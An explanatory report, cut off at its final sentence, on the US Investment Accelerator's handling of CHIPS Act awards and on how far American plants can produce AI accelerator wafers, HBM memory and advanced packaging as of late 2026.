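# The United States Investment Accelerator and the Domestic Supply of AI Chips

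## The office, its powers and the parts of an AI chip

The United States Investment Accelerator is an office of the US Department of Commerce. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 31 March 2025 to help companies that want to invest more than $1 billion in the country. The same order put it in charge of the CHIPS Program Office, which distributes federal money for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The new office took over contracts with most of the companies able to make AI chips in the United States, and it was instructed to negotiate better terms with them. AI chips need processor wafers, fast memory and packaging that joins the two, and in 2025 all three came mostly from East Asia.

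### From wafer to server

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. It has one or more processor dies at its center, which are rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies hold the model's numbers and deliver them fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia's B200, for instance, has two processor dies and eight memory stacks.

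Work on the processor starts in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines there build transistors and wiring on each wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across, by repeatedly printing patterns with light, etching them and adding material for months. AI processors are leading-edge logic, meaning that fabs make them with the newest manufacturing processes. Each generation of process has a name, such as N3 at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) or 18A at Intel, but the number in the name doesn't measure a physical size. Some of the dies, or individual chips, on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield.

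Memory comes from different fabs. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer thins the DRAM dies, runs metal-filled channels through them and bonds eight or more into a stack. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory. In TSMC's main method for AI chips, called CoWoS, machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board, then mount the assembly on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. Manufacturers test the dies before packaging and the whole package afterward, because if a dead processor die is discovered late, they have to scrap good memory along with it. Finally, server makers fix the accelerators to boards, add power, cooling and networking, and build the boards into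 racks.

These stages can take place in different countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) points out that unfinished chips often cross borders between plants. But the scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be finished. Suppose American fabs made two million B200 dies, enough for a million packages, but American plants could package only 200,000 and none made HBM. The country could finish no accelerators from its own parts. With imported memory it could finish 200,000, and the remaining 1.6 million dies would have to go abroad for packaging. A wafer fab in Arizona therefore only partly protects against an interruption in Asia.

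The United States made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale in 2022 and only 3% of the world's output of the two most common types of memory chip, according to an industry report cited in *Semiconductors* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO puts the American share of advanced packaging at about a quarter in 2020, but that figure covers many techniques and is a poor guide to the share of CoWoS-type packaging.

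### The 2022 money and how companies got it

The 2022 Act provided Maginative's *Trump Administration Launches Accelerator for $1 Billion+ Deals* total of $52.7 billion.

Funding for the semiconductor program has three parts: $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and, according to Manufacturing Dive, $13.2 billion for research and workforce training and $500 million for international supply-chain security. The Commerce Department controls all the manufacturing money and $11 billion of the research money.

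The department's inspector general (OIG) took stock just as the administrations changed. Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, published in June 2025, covers the period to 31 January 2025. By then the CHIPS Program Office had awarded up to $33.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans. About $4.6 billion remained unawarded, and administration took the rest. Six companies that matter for AI accelerators held $26.2 billion of the direct funding:

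| Company | Part of an AI accelerator | Direct funding | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processor wafers | $7.865 billion | none |
| TSMC | Processor wafers | $6.565 billion | $5 billion |
| Micron | Memory | $6.165 billion | none |
| Samsung | Processor wafers | $4.745 billion | none |
| SK hynix | Packaging of memory stacks | $458 million | $500 million |
| Amkor | Packaging | $407 million | none |

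Intel also had an award of up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies.

Leading-edge logic plants received $18.1 billion, leading-edge memory plants $6.1 billion and advanced packaging plants about $1.5 billion, so logic received roughly twelve times as much as packaging. Equal sums would have made little sense because the plants differ in cost. Still, the program's goals for 2030 were firmest on logic, where officials wanted about 20% of world production. They also wanted "multiple high-volume" packaging facilities and competitive DRAM, but set no separate goal for stacking DRAM into HBM.

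The government had not paid out most of this promised money by early March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025). GAO counted $6 billion in payments by July 2025.

The application process caused part of the delay. A company first submitted a statement of interest and then a full application, which officials judged on its merits. If they liked it, the two sides signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which gave the amount and form of the award but was not binding. Officials then checked the company's claims and risks before negotiating the final agreement. TSMC signed preliminary terms in April 2024 and received its final award that November. Intel and Micron took about as long.

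Even after signing a final award, a company received no money upfront, apart from some smaller sums for purposes such as training. It spent its own money to reach an agreed milestone and was paid after proving it had done so. Milestones covered construction, the installation of equipment and minimum levels of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that each could have an expected date, which the company could miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it lost the payment. If the company missed a third date, set for the whole project, Commerce could demand earlier payments back. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.865 billion to Intel, largely under new terms that removed its remaining milestones. All other recipients together had received about $5.2 billion.

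### What the executive order changed

Trump's order, which the White House published as *Establishing the United States Investment Accelerator*, directs the Accelerator to guide large investors through federal regulation, reduce regulatory burdens where the law allows, open access to national resources and laboratories, and work with state governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds faster permitting and a coordinated response when an investor's problem involves several agencies. On chips, the order calls for "negotiating much better deals than those of the previous administration."

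It does not define a better deal. A larger factory, an earlier opening, a smaller grant or a block of shares could each qualify, and a deal could have some of these without the others.

The order also brought no new money or legal authority. The Accelerator cannot waive a statute or overrule another agency, and it does not set tariffs or the investment tax credit, which Congress wrote into law. Its influence over chipmakers comes mainly from the CHIPS contracts, especially the money Commerce had not yet paid under them.

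Andrew Silberstein, who came from real estate investment and private equity, is the Accelerator's executive director. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced his appointment on 29 June 2026 and named Michael Grimes, a former Morgan Stanley banker, as his predecessor. In the same announcement, the department credited the office with overseeing negotiations for more than $500 billion in large projects and with a central role in carrying out investment pledges of $550 billion from Japan, $350 billion from South Korea and $250 billion from Taiwan. Commerce did not list the projects behind the $500 billion or separate chips from energy or minerals. The figure covers deals still under discussion, so it does not measure how many factories are operating.

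### Reopening the awards

Renegotiation of CHIPS awards began before the Accelerator existed. At a confirmation hearing in January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, would not promise to honor the awards without reading them. He did promise to enforce signed documents so that the government got "the benefit of the bargain," as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The same phrase appeared in the executive order two months later.

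In late February Grimes interviewed the staff of the CHIPS Program Office, and layoffs followed. A *New York Times* article, *Trump’s Call to Scrap Horrible Chip Program Spreads Panic* (2025), reported that 40 people were laid off, nearly a third of the office. SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, reported that 60 of 140 staff had left, a count that may include resignations. Meanwhile, officials were discussing changes to the conditions on awards, including the Biden administration's preference for companies that hired union construction workers and provided child care.

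On 4 March, Trump urged Congress to scrap the Act, arguing that tariffs would bring the factories without grants. Chip executives called their lawyers to ask how easily the government could end a signed contract, though many told one another that their agreements were safe.

They were partly right. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced. But the government and a company can agree to change a contract, and a company waiting for payment has reason to agree. GAO found that Commerce had negotiated amendments with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine of them changed their workforce terms, and the changes included dropping child-care requirements.

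Commerce also pressed for larger investments. In June 2025 Lutnick told senators that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than some of the existing terms. According to GAO's figures for July 2025, the median award was 14.2% of a project's expected capital spending, and only two of 40 projects were at 5% or below.

A company can meet Lutnick's 4% test by taking less money or by promising to spend more. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment. To reach 4%, Samsung would have to give up all but about $1.5 billion of the grant or raise its planned investment to nearly $119 billion. TSMC and Micron both fell below 4% by announcing more investment, and Micron's grant grew. No company has publicly met the test by giving up money. The test is a weak guide to production because an announcement improves the ratio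 immediately, years before any extra wafers are made.

### Shares in return for money

In August 2025 Commerce converted Intel's funding into a 9.9% stake in the company. Commerce has since considered equity when setting the size of new manufacturing awards, which GAO says it had not done before. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave shares valued at $277 million in exchange for a grant of the same amount.

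The practice has also spread to research money, which a different office handles. The CHIPS Research and Development Office and the CHIPS Program Office both belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency. However, the research office draws on the $11 billion fund, and the executive order put the Accelerator in charge of only the Program Office. MeriTalk reported in July 2025 that Bill Frauenhofer had been appointed to run the Program Office, but he now speaks for Commerce on research awards too, as executive director for semiconductor innovation and investment.

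The research office had money to spend because Commerce had canceled $7.8 billion of its earlier awards. Most of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research center. In September 2025 Commerce invited new proposals and warned that companies might have to offer shares, royalties or some other return. Quantum computing companies accepted such terms in May 2026, when NIST (2026) announced plans to fund them in exchange for minority stakes.

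On 29 July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent worth $874 million in all with seven more companies. The money is conditional on a minority, non-controlling stake in each company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries would receive the largest sum, up to $300 million, for optical connections built in beside AI processors. Kepler would receive up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for technology to stack and connect chips. The other four companies are working on an unconventional type of processor, insulating materials, ways to detect counterfeit chips, and a base material for optical parts.

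A letter of intent comes before the final award, which still requires further checks and approval, so the $874 million was neither paid nor fully committed when Commerce announced it. In October 2026 the department signed four more letters, for up to $389 million, covering power electronics and high-purity quartz. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) does not mention equity. Several of the July projects involve the memory and packaging that American accelerator production lacks, but they cover research into future methods. None of them covers a plant to make HBM or to package today's AI chips.

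## What TSMC and Intel have built and produced

By December 2026, two companies were making leading-edge processor wafers in the United States. TSMC was making N4 chips in Phoenix, including processors for Nvidia's AI accelerators. Intel was making 18A chips, mainly at Fab 52 in nearby Chandler. Most of these were CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run PCs and servers. The companies' other new fabs were at earlier stages.

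| Plant | Latest reported stage | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC first fab (N4) | Volume production | Late 2024 |
| TSMC second fab (N3) | Finished building, tools going in (October 2026) | Third quarter of 2027, as stated in October 2026 |
| TSMC third fab (N2 and A16) | Under construction, tools due in September 2027 (July 2026) | After the tools arrive |
| TSMC fourth fab | Site preparation (July 2026) | No date here |
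| TSMC fifth fab (A14 planned) | Groundbreaking (December 2026) | No public date |
| Intel Fab 52 (18A) | Volume production | 2025 |
| Intel Fab 62 | Under construction | Late 2028, on the schedule as of December 2026 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Under construction | 2030 or 2031, as stated in February 2025 |

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024. Its early customers included Apple, for phone processors, and AMD, for server CPUs. Nvidia followed with Blackwell, the generation of accelerators that includes the B200, and showed the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July 2026 the fab was still increasing its output and was contributing to TSMC's profits.

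But N4 is no longer TSMC's newest process. The company's Taiwanese fabs began N3 production in 2022 and N2 production in late 2025. Nvidia designed Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for N3, so TSMC can't make Rubin processors in Arizona until its second fab there opens.

The number of wafers the first fab makes is harder to establish. In May 2020, TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 a month. In December 2022, it planned to make more than 600,000 a year at the first two fabs together, or about 50,000 a month. It now advertises "tens of thousands" of wafers per month from the whole campus. These are all targets, and only the 2020 figure is for the first fab alone.

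Even at 20,000 wafers a month, the fab could make enough dies for 100,000 B200s a month if a quarter of the wafers carried Blackwell-size dies and two-thirds of those dies worked. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of that size, so the fab would produce 200,000 good dies a month, and each B200 uses two. Nvidia's actual share of the fab and its actual yield may be quite different, but one fab can clearly supply a significant number of accelerators if the other parts are available.

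The second fab will make N3 chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the building was complete and TSMC was installing tools, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Wei expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

In December 2022, TSMC planned to start N3 production in Arizona in 2026. By April 2024 it had pushed the target back to 2028, and in January 2026 it moved it up to the second half of 2027.

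TSMC plans to use the third fab for N2 and for A16, a later process that supplies power through the back of the chip. Chen reported in July 2026 that tools would start arriving in September 2027. On TSMC's current schedule, the second fab goes from its first tools to volume production in somewhat less than a year. At that pace, the third fab would start volume production around the middle of 2028, though a process new to the site could well take longer.

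The remaining fabs are further from production. TSMC was preparing the site of the fourth in July 2026 and broke ground on the fifth on 4 December. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) links the new campus to A14, the process after N2 and A16, but notes that TSMC gave no production date. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was also evaluating Texas as a production site and discussing possible cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant.

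### TSMC's pledges and costs

TSMC's promised U.S. investment has grown much faster than its U.S. production. The company pledged $12 billion in 2020 and had raised the total to $65 billion by April 2024. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. The July pledge raised the planned number of wafer and packaging plants to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC had already planned six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Only one of those six fabs is in volume production.

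There is no public sign that TSMC's $6.6 billion award has changed in size, though TSMC could be among the 14 companies that amended other terms. As TSMC pledged more investment, the grant apparently fell from about 10% of the pledge to 4% in March 2025 and 2.5% in July 2026.

Production outside Taiwan costs TSMC more. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in October 2026 that new overseas fabs would reduce the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly 2 percentage points that year. He expected the reduction to reach 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs started up.

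A reduction of 3 to 4 points would equal $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion a quarter at the revenue TSMC forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. The whole CHIPS grant would cover roughly a year of that. The comparison is loose because Huang's figure also includes fabs in Japan and does not account for tax credits. But TSMC can bear the cost, since its gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4%. Customers also pay part of it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan.

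### How the government became an Intel shareholder

TSMC kept its grant and announced more investment. Intel gave the government shares.

By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its $7.865 billion manufacturing award and was waiting for the other $5.695 billion. It also expected $3.17 billion from the Secure Enclave program. On 22 August Intel and the Commerce Department agreed that Intel would issue shares in return for both unpaid sums. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date, a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the terms.

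Commerce paid the $5.695 billion on 27 August and received 274.6 million shares. Intel placed another 158.7 million in escrow, to be released to the government as Secure Enclave payments arrive. Intel announced that the full 433.3 million shares came to a 9.9% stake at an average price of $20.47. The government had already promised Intel the $8.9 billion that the shares were exchanged for. Intel got most of the money sooner and with fewer conditions, while its existing shareholders ended up with a smaller share of the company.

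Under the agreement, if Intel has not received all of the Secure Enclave money when its eligibility ends, the government gets half of any shares still in escrow without further payment, and Intel cancels the rest.

Commerce also received five-year warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the division that runs its fabs, falls below 51%. The warrants make it more expensive for Intel to sell control of its factories, but they don't require it to build any.

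The government's stake in Intel gives officials little direct control. The Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters such as Intel's relationship with the government. The department could not sell the shares in the first year.

A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, describes the obligations that Commerce removed from the original award. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones to receive money. Instead, it certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce also dropped the requirement that Intel share cash from unusually profitable projects with the government, along with workforce requirements beyond those in the law.

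Intel still can't spend the award on dividends, share buybacks or plants abroad, and it still faces limits on expanding chip production in certain countries and on joint research with certain foreign organizations. If it breaks these rules, it could have to repay some or all of the money. But Commerce can no longer withhold part of this award because an Intel factory is late.

The new terms also rule out any later milestone payment for Intel's Ohio plant under the award. They remove the milestones and end the government's duty to pay anything more, apart from Secure Enclave money and anything the law requires. GAO's April 2026 total for payments to Intel was $7.865 billion, the entire award. Intel (2026) reported $167 million in government incentives for capital spending in the first half of 2026, but it did not break the sum down by program or factory.

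The deal has since become much better for the government. In the first half of 2026, Intel recorded a $13.6 billion accounting loss on the escrowed shares because their market value had risen. The loss involved no cash, but it accounts for most of Intel's reported loss for the period.

### What Intel makes on 18A

Fab 52 is in volume production, but Intel has been vague about its yield. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in October 2025 that 18A yields were improving "at a predictable rate," according to HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings*. That month David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, said the yields were high enough to supply products but too low for satisfactory profits. He expected them to reach a normal industry level in 2027.

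Intel had since cut 18A costs by 40%, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026), published after the company's third-quarter earnings call in October. A better yield lowers the cost of each working chip, so yield probably improved too. But faster production or cheaper materials could also have helped, and a cost figure doesn't show what share of the dies work.

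Intel's first 18A product was Panther Lake, a family of PC processors. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel launched Xeon 6+, its first server CPU made on 18A. AI servers need CPUs to prepare data and direct the accelerators, and AI agents have increased demand for them. Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 78% in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.3 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). But CPUs can't replace accelerators, so making more Xeons does little to reduce American dependence on TSMC for AI processors.

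Intel could not meet all the demand for its server chips that quarter, and Tan expected it to keep struggling. Martin (2026) reported in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Tan described three obstacles in late October. Yields and production times on Intel 3, an older process, were holding back supply. An explosion earlier that month had killed two workers and closed a fab in Israel, which would reduce shipments of even older server CPUs in the fourth quarter. The whole industry was also short of substrates, the bases on which manufacturers mount finished dies. This shortage affected 18A directly because Xeon 6+ needs substrates, and making more 18A wafers would not solve it.

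Most of Intel's foundry work is still for Intel. In the third quarter, the foundry's revenue was $6.7 billion, up 58%, and it lost $1.9 billion. Intel subtracted $6.3 billion in sales between its own divisions when it calculated company revenue, so sales to outside customers were probably a small part of the foundry's revenue.

Outside customers have begun to sign up for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. It entered risk production in June 2026, with Intel making small batches to prove that the process works. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, announced in August that it would use 18A-P. On 18 November Tan said that Intel had just signed its first outside 18A customer, without naming it. Intel did not explain how this deal differed from Socionext's (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Reports have also linked Apple to the process for future Mac chips, but neither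 Apple nor Intel has confirmed them.

None of these deals is known to involve an AI accelerator. Intel is planning its own AI chip, the GPU D-Series, but had not released it as of October 2026. The 18A process is working in the United States, but no accelerator is yet known to be in volume production on it.

### Intel's next process

In July 2025, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next major process, if it couldn't find a large outside customer. A year later it committed to 14A and planned to begin increasing production to high volume in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

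In October 2026 Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the files and rules engineers use to design chips for the 14A process. This version lets customers do serious design work before the process is ready. But Blackwood found no new high-volume outside customer for 14A in Intel's third-quarter announcement.

Intel has more money to spend than when it issued the warning. It raised $23 billion by selling new shares in 2026, about four times what Commerce paid it in August 2025. As of December 2026, Fab 62, beside Fab 52 in Arizona, was scheduled to add leading-edge capacity in late 2028.

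### The delayed plants in Ohio and Texas

Intel announced two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. By March 2024 it expected to finish the buildings in 2026 or 2027 and to begin operations about a year later. Intel said its schedules depended on business conditions, and journalists also cited the slow arrival of CHIPS money.

Intel announced the largest delay on 28 February 2025, a month before Trump created the Accelerator. It expected to finish the first fab in 2030 and open it in 2030 or 2031, with the second to follow in 2032. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the previous year, and said it wanted to match the start of production to demand and spend responsibly. It continued construction at a slower pace so that it could speed up if customers appeared. In July 2025 Intel slowed the work further, again citing demand.

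Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, is also late. In November 2021 Samsung planned to open it in the second half of 2024, but by October 2025 the company was aiming to start operations in 2026. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025, and Musk said that the Taylor plant would make Tesla's AI6 processor. The contract gives Samsung a reason to finish the plant, but it doesn't show that the plant is producing chips in volume.

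## What has been built for memory and packaging

Most of the American plants meant to supply memory and packaging for AI processors are still under construction. As of December 2026, no plant in the United States appears to make HBM in volume or to package Nvidia's accelerators. Micron said in June 2026 that it would produce its first leading-edge memory wafers in Idaho in mid-2027. Amkor said in October 2025 that its Arizona packaging plant would start production in early 2028. Intel already runs advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but Nvidia designed Blackwell for TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

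### Micron's award and its fabs

Micron signed its final CHIPS award in December 2024. NIST's *Department of Commerce Awards CHIPS Incentives to Micron* lists the award at up to $6.165 billion for fabs in Boise, Idaho, and Clay, New York. Officials expected the projects to help raise the American share of advanced memory production from less than 2% to about 10% by 2035. They proposed another $275 million for Micron's older fab in Manassas, Virginia, and Micron now reports a total of up to $6.4 billion across the three states.

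In June 2025, Micron added $30 billion to its investment plans to pay for a second Idaho fab, a larger and more modern plant in Virginia, and HBM packaging in the United States, BIC Magazine reported. That brought the total to about $200 billion, including $50 billion for research. In July 2026, Micron raised the total again, to more than $250 billion through 2035, according to Reuters' *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250 billion through 2035* (2026).

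Micron and the Commerce Department also amended the award. Construction Owners' *Micron Keeps NY Fab on Track, Accelerates Idaho Expansion* (2025) reported in November that the change moved about $1.2 billion from New York to Idaho. New York's share fell from $4.6 billion to $3.4 billion, which would leave about $2.8 billion for Idaho if the total stayed the same. The amendment also allowed the New York fab to start later, according to SemiMedia's *Micron delays New York DRAM fab startup, shifts focus to Idaho* (2025).

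Micron has since moved both Idaho dates earlier. In September 2025, it expected the first fab's first wafers in the second half of 2027. It had only begun designing the second fab, which was to add capacity "beyond 2028." By December 2025, it had moved the first fab's date up to mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025). On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron kept that date, said construction of both fabs was well under way, and expected the second fab's first wafers in late 2028.

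These dates are for first wafers. Volume production comes later because Micron has to raise the yield and customers have to test the chips before they buy them in quantity. Production in Idaho will probably add little to the memory supply before 2028.

Production at Micron's New York fabs is harder to date because the reports conflict. SemiMedia gives late 2033 for first production but late 2030 for commissioning the same fab. Construction Owners, drawing on the project's environmental impact statement, gives 2029 to 2030 for the first fab and 2045 for completing all four. The estimate of around 2030 stated in November 2025 is more believable for first output. Micron broke ground in January 2026 and announced in July that it had poured the first concrete (Micron, 2026).

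The Virginia plant is further along. Micron said in June 2026 that it had started making DDR4 memory there on its 1-alpha process, which it was bringing over from Taiwan. Carmakers and defense contractors buy this kind of memory. This is a case of onshoring, but DDR4 is not used in HBM.

### Where Micron makes HBM

The Idaho fabs will make DRAM wafers. Micron needs a different kind of plant to turn them into HBM, and its existing one is in Taiwan. In June 2026, Micron said a site in Singapore would add meaningfully to its HBM packaging capacity from the first half of 2027. Unless it opens an American stacking line first, Micron will have to ship Idaho dies meant for HBM to Asia before they can go into an accelerator.

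Micron plans to stack HBM in the United States. Micron's *U.S. expansion* lists "end-to-end advanced HBM packaging capabilities" among its projects. But the company does not appear to have announced a start date, and reports disagree about the location. In mid-2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the work would be in Manassas, while Construction Owners tied it to the Idaho expansion that November. The NIST announcement of the June 2025 expansion mentions HBM packaging separately from both sites. Without a confirmed site or date, it's hard to count on any output by 2028.

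Leading-edge DRAM wafers do not all have to become HBM, and while ordinary memory is this scarce, Micron has a good reason to sell some of Idaho's output as ordinary DRAM. HBM takes more wafer area than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, and Micron says this penalty grows with each generation. HBM has also been less profitable lately, though Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September 2026 that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap, according to Wallstreetcn's report of the earnings call.

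Micron can afford a stacking plant. It planned to spend about $25 billion on plants and equipment in the first half of its 2027 financial year, roughly four times its whole CHIPS award. It also planned to return more cash to shareholders, mainly through share buybacks, from 9 December 2026, two years after it signed the award.

### SK hynix in Indiana

SK hynix plans to stack HBM in the United States from DRAM made in South Korea. In April 2024 it announced a $3.87 billion packaging and research plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, where production is due to begin in the second half of 2028. The Commerce Department finalized its award in December 2024. In May 2025 the city council approved rezoning for the site over objections from some residents.

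SK hynix's Indiana project was still active in October 2026, when HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos chipgyártási alkut kötött a GF és a TSMC* (2026) listed the company among those moving packaging and memory assembly to the United States. The project does not yet supply HBM. SK hynix is also spending on a new packaging plant in Cheongju, South Korea. Futurum Group's *Micron's $250B U.S. Investment Finds Its Edge on Korea's Memory Juggernaut* puts that plant's cost at about $12.9 billion, more than three times the announced cost of the Indiana project.

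The Indiana plant would protect American buyers against a stoppage at SK hynix's Korean packaging lines. It would not help for long if the Korean DRAM fabs stopped, because it would run out of dies to stack.

### Amkor in Peoria

Amkor, based in Arizona, packages and tests chips for other companies, mostly in Asia. In November 2023 it announced plans for a plant costing about $2 billion in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix and a short drive from TSMC's fabs. According to NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, Commerce agreed to provide up to $407 million toward the project's $1.7 billion of capital spending, with mass production expected from the end of 2027.

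In August 2025, Amkor exchanged its original site in Peoria for a 104-acre one elsewhere in the city. When it broke ground that October, it raised the planned investment to $7 billion over two phases. It expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, a few months later than planned for the smaller project. If the grant is still $407 million, it now covers about 6% of the planned spending, down from 24%.

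Apple is to be the first and largest customer. Amkor will package and test processors that TSMC makes for Apple in Phoenix. These processors now have to leave the country for that work. They are mainly small chips for phones and computers, and they don't need HBM.

Nvidia's accelerators need CoWoS, a more difficult kind of packaging. TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum in October 2024 under which TSMC would buy advanced packaging, including CoWoS, from Amkor's Peoria plant. In April 2025 Nvidia named Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, as its partners for packaging and testing in Arizona. None of these announcements gave the number of accelerators the plant would package.

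According to NIST, Amkor's original plant was to process about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million units a month. Only about 16 packages the size of Nvidia's B200 fit on a wafer, so even if Amkor used every wafer for them, it would make 232,000 a month. Nearly all of the 3.7 million units must therefore be much smaller chips.

### TSMC, Intel and GlobalFoundries

TSMC has no CoWoS plant in Arizona yet. In January 2026 Wei said TSMC was applying for permits to build the first of its planned packaging plants there. HardverFokusz.hu reported in October that the company was also building up the ability to stack dies there. The packaging plants would serve customers whose processors TSMC already makes in Phoenix, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. For now, those customers depend on TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan and on other packaging companies.

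Packaging capacity in Taiwan is growing quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report, reports an estimated capacity of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. If the Peoria plant used all 14,500 of its wafers for CoWoS, it would add less than 6% to the planned 2028 capacity.

Intel is the exception, because its packaging plant is open. It began production at Fab 9 in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024, after spending $3.5 billion on its packaging operations in the state. Intel's two main methods are Foveros, which stacks dies vertically, and EMIB, which joins side-by-side dies through small silicon bridges buried in the base of the package. EMIB can connect processors to HBM, as it did in a data center GPU that Intel released in 2023.

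So far Intel has used these lines mainly for its own products. AsiaAI.FYI says the CoWoS shortage is forcing designers of AI chips to consider Intel, which could make New Mexico important sooner than any of the plants in Arizona. But a company with a chip laid out for CoWoS has to redesign the package for EMIB and test it before Intel can package the chip, and it still has to buy HBM from abroad.

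In October 2026 TSMC also made a deal with GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that stopped developing the newest processes in 2018. GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the finely wired layers that sit under the processor and memory, at its fab in Malta, New York. Some headlines described the deal as help with packaging, but it covers only part of that work because GlobalFoundries will not mount chips on the interposers. The company's announcement, *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers* (Design & Reuse), calls this the first American source of the part. The agreement runs for an initial five years and is worth $2 billion. *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that production will start ramping up in the first half of 2028.

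Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* says the deal will let TSMC's customers market their products as completely made and packaged in America. That seems too generous, because someone still has to do the packaging in the United States and supply the HBM. The interposers are also for CoWoS-S, which puts one large piece of silicon under all the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges in a layer of other material. The Malta interposers would therefore suit some AI chips, but not a B200 as Nvidia now builds it.

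### The route of one Blackwell wafer

In 2026 a processor wafer from Phoenix still has to go to Taiwan before Nvidia has anything to sell.

| Step | Country |
|---|---|
| TSMC makes the processor wafer in Phoenix | United States |
| SK hynix makes DRAM and stacks it into HBM | South Korea |
| Micron, another supplier, makes DRAM and stacks it | Taiwan and Japan for DRAM, Taiwan for stacking |
| TSMC makes the wiring layer and joins the dies and HBM | Taiwan |
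| Server makers mount the accelerators on boards and build the racks | Taiwan, Mexico or the United States |

Server assembly, the last step, has begun to move to the United States. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to build AI computers in Texas, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. An accelerator can therefore start in Arizona, go to Taiwan, and return to the United States to be installed in a server in Texas. If shipping through Taiwan became impossible, the Texas plants would run out of accelerators even though the Phoenix fab could still make wafers.

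### How many accelerators could the country finish?

Besides its two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, each B200 needs one packaging slot, meaning a place on a line that can join them. Monthly output can't be higher than the smallest of these three numbers:

- processor dies divided by two
- HBM stacks divided by eight
- packaging slots

The earlier estimate that TSMC's first fab could supply dies for 100,000 B200s a month assumed 20,000 wafers, with a quarter of them for Blackwell. For 2026, we assume that the United States makes no HBM, since NIST said in June 2025 that all leading-edge DRAM came from overseas, and the Idaho fabs have not opened. We also assume that it has no packaging capacity for Blackwell, because Intel's lines use a different method. Under these assumptions, the country cannot finish any B200s, even with imported memory.

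The sum for the end of 2028 needs more assumptions, and most of them are generous:

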